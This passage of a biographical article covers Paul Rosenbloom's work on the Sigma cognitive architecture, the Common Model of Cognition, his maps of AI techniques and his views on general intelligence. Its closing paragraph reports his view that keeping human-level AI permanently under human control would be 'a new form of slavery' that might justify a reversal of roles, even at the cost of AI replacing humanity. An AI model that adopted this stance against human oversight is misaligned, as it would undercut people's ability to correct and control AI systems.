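Sigma has a cognitive layer, where programmers write predicates and conditionals, and a graphical layer below it that does the computing. A predicate defines something that working memory can hold, such as the weather. A conditional links predicates, as a rule does, and can include a table like the one above. For each part of a conditional, the programmer decides whether messages flow one way, as in a rule, or both ways, as in probabilistic reasoning. A compiler then turns the predicates and conditionals into a factor graph.

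In each cycle, Sigma takes in perceptions, passes messages through the graph, makes decisions, learns, and acts. If it cannot select an operator or apply one it has selected, it reaches an impasse, much as Soar does.

Sigma learns by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly changes numbers by small amounts in whatever direction improves the fit to experience. The messages that arrive at a table indicate this direction. For example, after Sigma observes rain and an umbrella together, 0.9 might rise to 0.91 and 0.1 fall to 0.09. Sigma adjusts every table in long-term memory this way on every cycle.

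In *Supraarchitectural Capability Integration*, Rosenbloom explains how this solved Soar's old problem with learning facts. Soar could memorize a fact only by creating an artificial impasse, but Sigma learns facts in the background. Its tables can store facts with their probabilities, and it can choose the best answer from memory within a single cycle, whereas Soar decided only what to do next.

### New abilities from existing parts

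Laird had given Soar a separate module for episodic memory. In *Deconstructing Episodic Memory and Learning in Sigma*, Rosenbloom (2014) produced the same ability mainly from conditionals and gradient descent. On each cycle, Sigma learns to associate the features of the current situation with the current time. To recall an experience, it calculates which past time best fits the current cues. It scores each time by multiplying how well the features match by a weight for the time itself.

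Recent times have larger weights, although nobody programmed them that way. Each cycle increases the weight of the current time and then scales all the weights down. Older times have been scaled down more often, so the weights decrease exponentially with age.

To test the memory, Rosenbloom gave Sigma four experiences, with these features among others:

| Time | What it was | Color | Alive | Legs |
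|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walker | silver | no | 4 |
| 2 | human | white | yes | 2 |
| 3 | human | brown | yes | 2 |
| 4 | dog | silver | yes | 4 |

Given the cue "silver", it recalled the dog, the more recent of the two matches. Given "not alive, four legs", it recalled the walker, which was older but matched both cues. Given "not alive, two legs", it recalled the brown human, although no experience matched both cues. This choice was partly an accident of the learning procedure, which gave more weight to a match on legs because that feature had more possible values.

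Recalling an experience also increased its weight, an effect Rosenbloom had not planned. This resembles base-level activation, a mechanism in John Anderson's ACT-R architecture that makes recently and frequently used memories easier to retrieve.

To support the new ability, he had to add a generator that writes three conditionals for each feature, one each for learning, selecting and retrieving, and he adjusted some of the learning settings. Sigma also slowed down as the memory grew, because every update sent messages about the whole memory.

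He had already obtained reinforcement learning in a similar way. Conditionals pass expected rewards backward from each location to the one before it, reducing them at every step, and gradient descent stores the results. If the goal is worth 12 and each step back multiplies the value by 0.9, moving to the goal is worth 10.8 and the move before that about 9.7.

Ustun, Rosenbloom and colleagues tested this on a toy problem, Frozen Lake, in *Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations* (2021, first presented in 2018). An agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes in the ice, but it slips, so each move is equally likely to end in any of three neighboring squares. Sigma's basic reinforcement learning had difficulty finding a path. The researchers then let it learn where its moves led and where the holes were, and used this knowledge to make risky moves less likely. Its average chance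 of reaching the goal in testing was then 79 percent. The experiment is good evidence that different kinds of knowledge combine easily in Sigma, but not that Sigma is an especially strong learner.

The same paper describes a simulated shop where a guard has to catch a thief who might run either to the door he came in by or to the door nearest the goods. The guard first learns how valuable each move would be to a thief heading for each door. Then, as the thief moves, the guard raises the probability of the door that makes each step more valuable. In the runs, the guard identified the correct door very quickly. This method built on work with ICT researcher David Pynadath on how an agent can model other minds. Meanwhile, the thief used the same gradient descent to learn a map of the shop on a 31-by-31 grid.

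With Gratch and Ustun, Rosenbloom also returned to emotion, where he had made little progress in Soar. They concentrated on appraisals, the quick judgments about a situation that many psychologists think underlie emotions. In Sigma, surprise is the amount by which a new observation changes what the system has learned. Ustun and colleagues had an agent search for an object in a virtual building with no instructions on how to explore. It went to whatever was most surprising or closest to its goal, and otherwise to the areas it had learned least about. It always found the object, though it could take much longer than a purpose-built search program.

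Two early papers on Sigma won prizes from researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Recent Publications*, a paper on reusing Sigma's memory mechanisms for problem solving won the 2011 Kurzweil Award for best AGI idea. The original paper on reinforcement learning in Sigma won the 2012 award for best AGI paper.

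### Speech and neural networks

Perception was a harder test of grand unification, because rule-based architectures usually leave it to separate modules. In *Isolated word recognition in the Sigma cognitive architecture*, Joshi, Rosenbloom and Ustun (2014) had Sigma recognize single spoken words with the same conditionals and message passing that it used for thinking. They used a hidden Markov model, a standard technique that treats speech as a sequence of hidden states. The model requires estimates of which acoustic signals each state tends to produce and which states tend to follow it. Sigma learned most of these estimates through gradient descent.

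Himanshu Joshi, a doctoral student of Rosenbloom's, completed a dissertation on speech and language in Sigma in 2018. By then he, Rosenbloom and Ustun had extended the work to recognizing individual speech sounds in continuous speech from different speakers. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies reports that this required only additional knowledge, not new architectural mechanisms. These experiments are important because of the shared mechanism. Joshi and colleagues describe the 2014 task as a simple variant of speech recognition, and it does not make Sigma a competitor to dedicated speech systems.

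Adding neural networks to Sigma took more adjustment. In *Toward a Neural-Symbolic Sigma*, presented in 2017, Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun wrote each layer of a network as one conditional, with the weights in the conditional's table. They trained the network by backpropagation, the standard method, which sends errors backward through the network to correct the weights. Sending errors along the same links as the forward messages would have broken the rules of factor graphs, so the researchers built a second graph to carry the errors, and it shared its weights with the first.

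They compared Sigma with PyBrain, an ordinary neural-network library, using the same settings. The tasks were identifying iris species from flower measurements, predicting the position of a robot arm, and recognizing handwritten digits.

| Task | Training and test examples | Result for both systems | Seconds per training pass, PyBrain | Seconds per training pass, Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irises | 138, 12 | 91.7% correct | 0.08 | 0.22 |
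| Robot arm | 6,530, 838 | error of 0.173 | 3.5 | 54.3 |
| Digits | 10,000, 10,000 | 86.7% correct | 9.8 | 1,029 |

The identical results are strong evidence that Sigma's version of backpropagation works, although the iris test adds little evidence because it used only 12 flowers, of which 11 (91.7 percent) were classified correctly. Sigma was about 100 times slower on the digits. The networks were small, and specialized networks already recognized more than 99 percent of such digits. Rosenbloom and colleagues also tried target propagation, which sends desired values backward instead of errors, but it did not produce reasonable results on these tasks.

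### What Sigma could not do

Sigma's most serious gap was its lack of chunking, the mechanism that had established Rosenbloom's reputation. Gradient descent changes the numbers in existing tables but cannot create a new rule. Rosenbloom tried for years to add a form of chunking, sometimes only for rules and sometimes for every kind of structure in Sigma, but every attempt failed. As a result, people or templates had to supply the structures within which Sigma learned. In this respect Sigma was a step backward from early Soar, which could build its own rules from experience.

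Sigma was also slow, taking 103 milliseconds per decision on the handwritten digits, about twice Newell's estimate for a person. Rosenbloom and colleagues expected that planned improvements to message handling and the use of graphics chips would close much of the gap with PyBrain.

The demonstrations were also small. None gave Sigma extensive knowledge of the world, so they don't show whether its mechanisms would still work well together at that scale. Ustun and colleagues call their models proofs of concept. Few people outside USC could develop them further, because Sigma never attracted a community like Soar's. Most of its development came from Rosenbloom, Ustun, and a handful of students and programmers. Sigma is good evidence that a few mechanisms can produce an unusually wide range of abilities, but much weaker evidence that those abilities can reach a useful standard.

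### Sigma after Rosenbloom

Several people have tried to rebuild Sigma in faster or more modern forms. *PySigma* (Zhou and Ustun, 2021) presented a new formulation in Python. Rosenbloom writes that it is designed for continuous data and might eventually support a version of chunking. Joshi has worked on a fast, stripped-down version in C++. Ustun's research on simulated characters, the most promising application for Sigma, has moved to other methods, such as multi-agent reinforcement learning.

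Sigma is probably no longer under sustained development, though related work continued until at least 2024. The list of Sigma publications from USC's Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) ends in 2019, but an undated ICT page, *Cognitive Architecture*, still describes the effort as current and names Ustun as its research lead. *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models* (2024), by Joshi and Ustun, uses Soar and Sigma to discuss how to combine cognitive architectures with large language models. Rosenbloom expects to do no more work on Sigma himself, but he still sees untapped potential in it, including possible serious applications.

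## The Common Model of Cognition and the years as professor emeritus, 2013–2026

While building Sigma, Rosenbloom also began looking for what cognitive architectures have in common. In 2013 he and Christian Lebiere, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, organized an AAAI symposium on "integrated cognition". Lebiere had earned his doctorate under John Anderson and worked on Anderson's architecture, ACT-R. He and Rosenbloom had both complained that no single conference covered all the work on architectures.

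Lebiere closed the symposium with a talk on what he thought everyone's architectures shared. He called this a standard model of the mind, after the Standard Model of particle physics. The audience came from AI, cognitive science, robotics and neural modeling, and Rosenbloom was astonished that they agreed. Laird, who had attended the talk, soon joined Lebiere and Rosenbloom. The three published "A Standard Model of the Mind" in *AI Magazine* in 2017, with Lebiere representing ACT-R, Laird representing Soar, and Rosenbloom representing Sigma.

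At a second symposium that year, nearly everyone accepted the paper as a starting point, but many disliked the name. They remembered the "Standard Theory" in linguistics, which had put pressure on researchers to conform, and feared the same in their own field. After several rounds of voting, the community chose "Common Model of Cognition".

Rosenbloom thinks the model may have a larger and more lasting impact than Soar, Sigma or ACT-R. His memoir is not a neutral source on this, because Lebiere edited it for the journal, though several reviewers also commented on it.

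### What the model contains

The Common Model is not a program. It describes what a humanlike mind needs, whether the mind belongs to a person or a machine, and it deliberately leaves out anything on which researchers do not agree. It has five main parts. One is working memory, which plays the same role as in Soar. The other four are:

- Procedural memory holds skills, in a form similar to rules.
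- Declarative memory holds facts and events.
- Perception takes in information from the outside world.
- Action, or motor control, moves the body.

Perception has a direct link to action, but otherwise the parts communicate only through working memory. Procedural memory can read all of working memory. Each of the other parts has a buffer, a small area of working memory that holds requests to that part and its results.

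On each cycle of the Common Model, procedural memory selects one action, and that action changes working memory. In people, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, the same as Newell's estimate for Soar.

1. Perception puts the question in its buffer.
2. A rule matches the question and asks declarative memory for the answer.
3. Declarative memory puts "Paris" in its buffer.
4. Another rule matches this and tells the motor system to say it.

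The two rules take one cycle each, or about a tenth of a second together. Hearing, remembering and speaking take additional time.

The model also includes sixteen assumptions about how the parts work. One is that memories consist of symbols with numbers attached, such as how recently the mind used them. Another is that learning happens gradually, as a side effect of doing other things.

Rosenbloom regards ACT-R, Soar and Sigma as variants of the model, but they differ considerably:

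| | ACT-R | Soar | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | One store for rules, one for facts and events | Separate stores for rules, facts and experiences | One general memory that can do all these jobs |
| Learns new rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| If no action can be selected | No special mechanism | Creates a subgoal | Creates a subgoal |

Sigma fits the Common Model less well than Soar or ACT-R does, because the model treats procedural and declarative memory as separate parts of the architecture, whereas in Sigma they are different uses of the same memory. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 158 Paul Rosenbloom*, Rosenbloom said that the field has a "big two", Soar and ACT-R, and that Sigma is in the Common Model because he helped develop it.

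### How broad is the consensus?

One objection is that the model reflects a single tradition. All three founders earned their doctorates in computer science at Carnegie Mellon. Jackson noted in *Toward Human-Level Models of Minds* that the 2013 symposium had represented the field broadly, but the follow-up focused on three architectures.

Rosenbloom replies that ACT-R and Soar started from quite different ideas and grew more alike over the decades. Anderson had begun the line of work that led to ACT-R before he moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1978. The founders also considered other architectures, and researchers have since matched more than a dozen to the model.

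This is a partial answer. The convergence of the two architectures would be better evidence that both are right about something if they had developed independently, but Anderson and Newell worked at the same university for fourteen years, and Anderson served on Rosenbloom's thesis committee. A dozen architectures is also a small share of the field, since one survey counted 195, past and present. Rosenbloom told Brain Inspired that very few of these follow the model as their creators describe them, though many can be reinterpreted to fit. He also sees a danger in dismissing architectures that do not fit as not humanlike.

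In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord doubted that even ACT-R and Soar agree. Each buffer in ACT-R holds one item, while Soar's working memory has no fixed limit. If working memory holds what a person is conscious of, the two architectures differ greatly in how much a person can be conscious of. Bello and Bringsjord wanted a rigorous demonstration of convergence, such as a theorem, instead of diagrams with similar boxes and arrows.

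Their other complaint was that the model leaves out consciousness. They anticipated the reply that researchers have no consensus on it, and pointed out that the model includes working memory, which researchers also disagree about. Rosenbloom thinks "no one knows what they're talking about" when they discuss consciousness. He prefers to work on specific abilities that people associate with it, such as reflecting on one's own thoughts.

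The disagreement is partly about how abstract a model should be. A more abstract model fits more architectures but predicts less about any of them. Hinrichs and Forbus (2017) made a similar point in *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds*. For the mind, they saw no equivalent of the symmetry laws that make the Standard Model of physics predictive. The Common Model is therefore more convincing as a shared vocabulary for comparing architectures than as an established theory.

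### A test using brain scans

The best evidence for the model comes from brain scans rather than from research on architectures. Andrea Stocco of the University of Washington led a study, published with colleagues in 2021, that tested whether the model's parts and links match the large-scale organization of the brain. It used scans of 200 people performing tasks from seven domains, including language and working memory. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain data.

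The researchers first matched each part of the model to a brain region. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, which applies the model to Parkinson's disease, lists typical matches:

| Part of the model | Brain region |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex |
| Procedural memory | Basal ganglia |
| Declarative memory | Hippocampus and medial temporal lobe |
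| Perception | Sensory cortices |
| Action | Motor cortex |

Stocco and colleagues then used dynamic causal modeling, which estimates how strongly brain regions influence one another, given a proposed pattern of connections. The method scores each pattern on how well it accounts for the scans, with a penalty for complexity. They compared the Common Model with two families of rivals from neuroscience. In hub-and-spoke models, regions communicate through one central region. In hierarchical models, information passes through a series of levels. The comparison overwhelmingly favored the Common Model.

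This result surprised Rosenbloom, who had not expected to learn anything about the brain from such an abstract model. It supports the model's pattern of connections, but only shows that this pattern outperformed the alternatives tested. It doesn't show that the brain uses rules or symbols, and the scans track blood flow over seconds, far too slowly to detect a 50-millisecond cycle. The test was also not fully independent, because Rosenbloom, Laird and Lebiere were among the paper's authors.

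The podcast's host, Paul Middlebrooks, also pointed out that psychologists designed the tasks around categories such as working memory, so it may not be surprising that a model with the same categories fits the results. Rosenbloom accepted that this criticism could apply to the test, as it does to much of experimental psychology.

A follow-up, *The Structured Mind at Rest*, extended the method to people who were not performing a task. It also used narrower brain regions, based on many earlier studies, whereas the 2021 test had searched broad areas that varied with the task.

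### Emotion and self-monitoring

Extending the model has been slow. The community set up eight working groups on topics such as language and emotion. The founders chose not to lead any of them so that others would take charge. Some groups produced reports, but all of them eventually became inactive. Rosenbloom thinks the Common Model was only a side interest for most members. He, Laird and Lebiere took back the lead and added Stocco to their group.

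Their first new topic was emotion. A workshop in June 2022 ended with rough agreement on a diagram, which the four of them then developed with two other participants. The result was a proposal by Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, to add two parts to the model:

- A metacognitive assessment module monitors the mind itself and detects such things as surprise and familiarity.
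- An emotion module combines these signals with information from the body, perception and working memory. It produces a few numbers, such as how pleasant and how intense the emotion is.

Emotion then changes how the other parts work. For example, someone who understands a spoken threat might become afraid, which prepares the body to react and affects which memories come to mind. In the proposal, this is separate from reasoning about emotions, which the existing parts of the model can already do. One precedent was Sigma, where surprise and desirability guided attention.

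The proposal is not part of the Common Model. Rosenbloom and colleagues twice emailed the workshop's participants for their views, the second time with a questionnaire, but could not get a consensus even among them. The proposal also leaves basic questions open, including whether metacognitive assessment is a separate module.

A year later, the four turned to metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, argued that it needs no separate reasoning system. A mind can use its ordinary abilities if working memory contains information about its own processing. They proposed three additions:

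- reports on the state of each module, such as a failure to remember something
- episodic memory, so that the mind can review what it did
- a way to imagine past or future situations without confusing them with the present

The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for every item. When its instructor tells it to do better, the robot recalls what it did and notices that it keeps closing the door only to open it again. It then imagines finishing with one item while others remain, and learns to leave the door open. The paper shows how the extended model could account for metacognition, but provides no new evidence that people think this way.

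### Honors and retirement

According to his curriculum vitae, Rosenbloom became a Fellow of the Cognitive Science Society in 2014 and of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2017. He was president of USC's faculty in 2017–18. In 2018 he and Laird won the Herbert A. Simon Prize for Advances in Cognitive Systems for their work on Soar.

Since becoming a professor emeritus in 2022, he has concentrated on theory. Besides the Common Model, his main project is a way of mapping the techniques that AI and cognitive science use.

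### Mapping AI techniques

The maps grew out of his attempts to explain how Sigma could do so much with so few mechanisms. They classify techniques by simple either-or distinctions. The first is whether processing runs in one direction or can run in any direction. A rule runs only from its conditions to its action, while a logical statement can support inferences in several directions. The second is whether the technique has to make choices along the way. Together, these give four types, which Rosenbloom uses to compare whole systems:

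| Type | Soar | AlphaZero | Common Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction: one direction, no choices | Rules | Neural network | Procedural memory |
| Reasoning: any direction, no choices | Facts and episodes | None | Declarative memory |
| Deliberation: one direction, with choices | Selecting and applying operators | Game moves | Selecting and executing actions |
| Reflection: any direction, with choices | Subgoals | Tree search | None |

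On this map, Soar is close to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Most people would put the two at opposite ends of AI, calling AlphaZero a neural network and Soar a symbolic system. But AlphaZero's network reacts to a position immediately, much as Soar's rules do, and its tree search explores possible moves, much as Soar does in a subgoal. The symbolic-neural difference appears only when Rosenbloom adds a third distinction, between symbols and numbers.

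The map also reveals gaps. AlphaZero has no memory for facts, and the Common Model has no mechanism for reflection, a gap that the 2025 proposal on metacognition begins to address. Such gaps are not necessarily flaws, since AlphaZero plays superbly anyway and Rosenbloom does not claim that every system needs all four types. The maps help reveal similarities that labels hide, but they don't predict how well a system will perform. They also simplify heavily. Rosenbloom places 31 older distinctions, including rules versus logic and skill versus knowledge, under the single heading of one direction versus any direction.

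He has also reconsidered one of Newell's central ideas. In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed that a physical system that manipulates symbols has everything necessary for general intelligence, and that any generally intelligent system must be of this kind. In *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023), Rosenbloom argued that later work on neural networks and cognitive architectures had weakened this claim. He proposed replacing it with a hybrid version that includes numbers as well as symbols. The paper won the best paper prize at that year's AGI conference.

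Rosenbloom brings much of this work together in *On Minds: Reflections of a Cognitive Architect* (MIT Press, 2026). Booksellers list its publication date as August 25, 2026, and it appears to have no reviews yet. The first part examines the concepts of architecture, symbol, intelligence and theory. The second presents the maps, and the third looks back on his career.

### His views on general intelligence and AI risk

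Rosenbloom's goal since the 1970s has been general, human-level intelligence. When he spoke to Muehlhauser in September 2013, neural networks had recently become the best systems for recognizing images, but no program could hold a general conversation. He thought combining cognitive architectures with probabilistic graphical models, as Sigma did, was a particularly promising route. In 2022, he, Lebiere and Laird wrote a short article for *The Conversation* about the Common Model and artificial general intelligence.

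So far, the greatest progress toward general systems has come from large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, a different approach from Rosenbloom's. He spoke openly of his surprise in the Brain Inspired interview, which came out in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT. He said that he understood the technology but not how it could work so well, and compared it to magic. His best explanation was that a model trained on text about nearly everything people know must absorb some of that knowledge.

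Rosenbloom expected AI progress to level off, as it had after earlier booms, but said he could not predict when and that it might not have happened yet. He called language models "the next great model of the subconscious", meaning that they lacked abilities that full intelligence needs, such as knowing when they were wrong. He expected developers to add more of these abilities. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which fits his prediction, though mostly through more neural-network training rather than a cognitive architecture like his.

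In his memoir, which the journal accepted in January 2024, Rosenbloom describes generative AI as combining "awe-inspiring generality" with "dangerous incompleteness". He expects its shortcomings to revive interest in cognitive architectures.

He has said little publicly about the risks of AI. His fullest comments appear to be in the 2013 interview, where he stressed that he had no special expertise. He expected work on AGI to have near-term effects like those of other computing, including eliminating some jobs and creating others. He was unsure whether AI could greatly exceed people in general intelligence, since evolution might already have brought humans close to the best possible for their environment. But he thought that even an endless supply of systems as intelligent as the smartest person could change the world, and that people would then probably have to enhance themselves, through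 genetics or by merging with machines, or become marginal to the economy.

He also opposed keeping such systems permanently under human control. He doubted that anyone could guarantee such control, and thought that if the systems equaled or surpassed people, controlling them would be "a new form of slavery" that degraded both sides and might even justify a reversal of roles. He wanted a broader ethics that assigns rights and responsibilities according to a being's abilities, whether natural or artificial, and he accepted that this might allow AI to replace humanity. He did not explain how people should protect themselves from an intelligent system with harmful goals.
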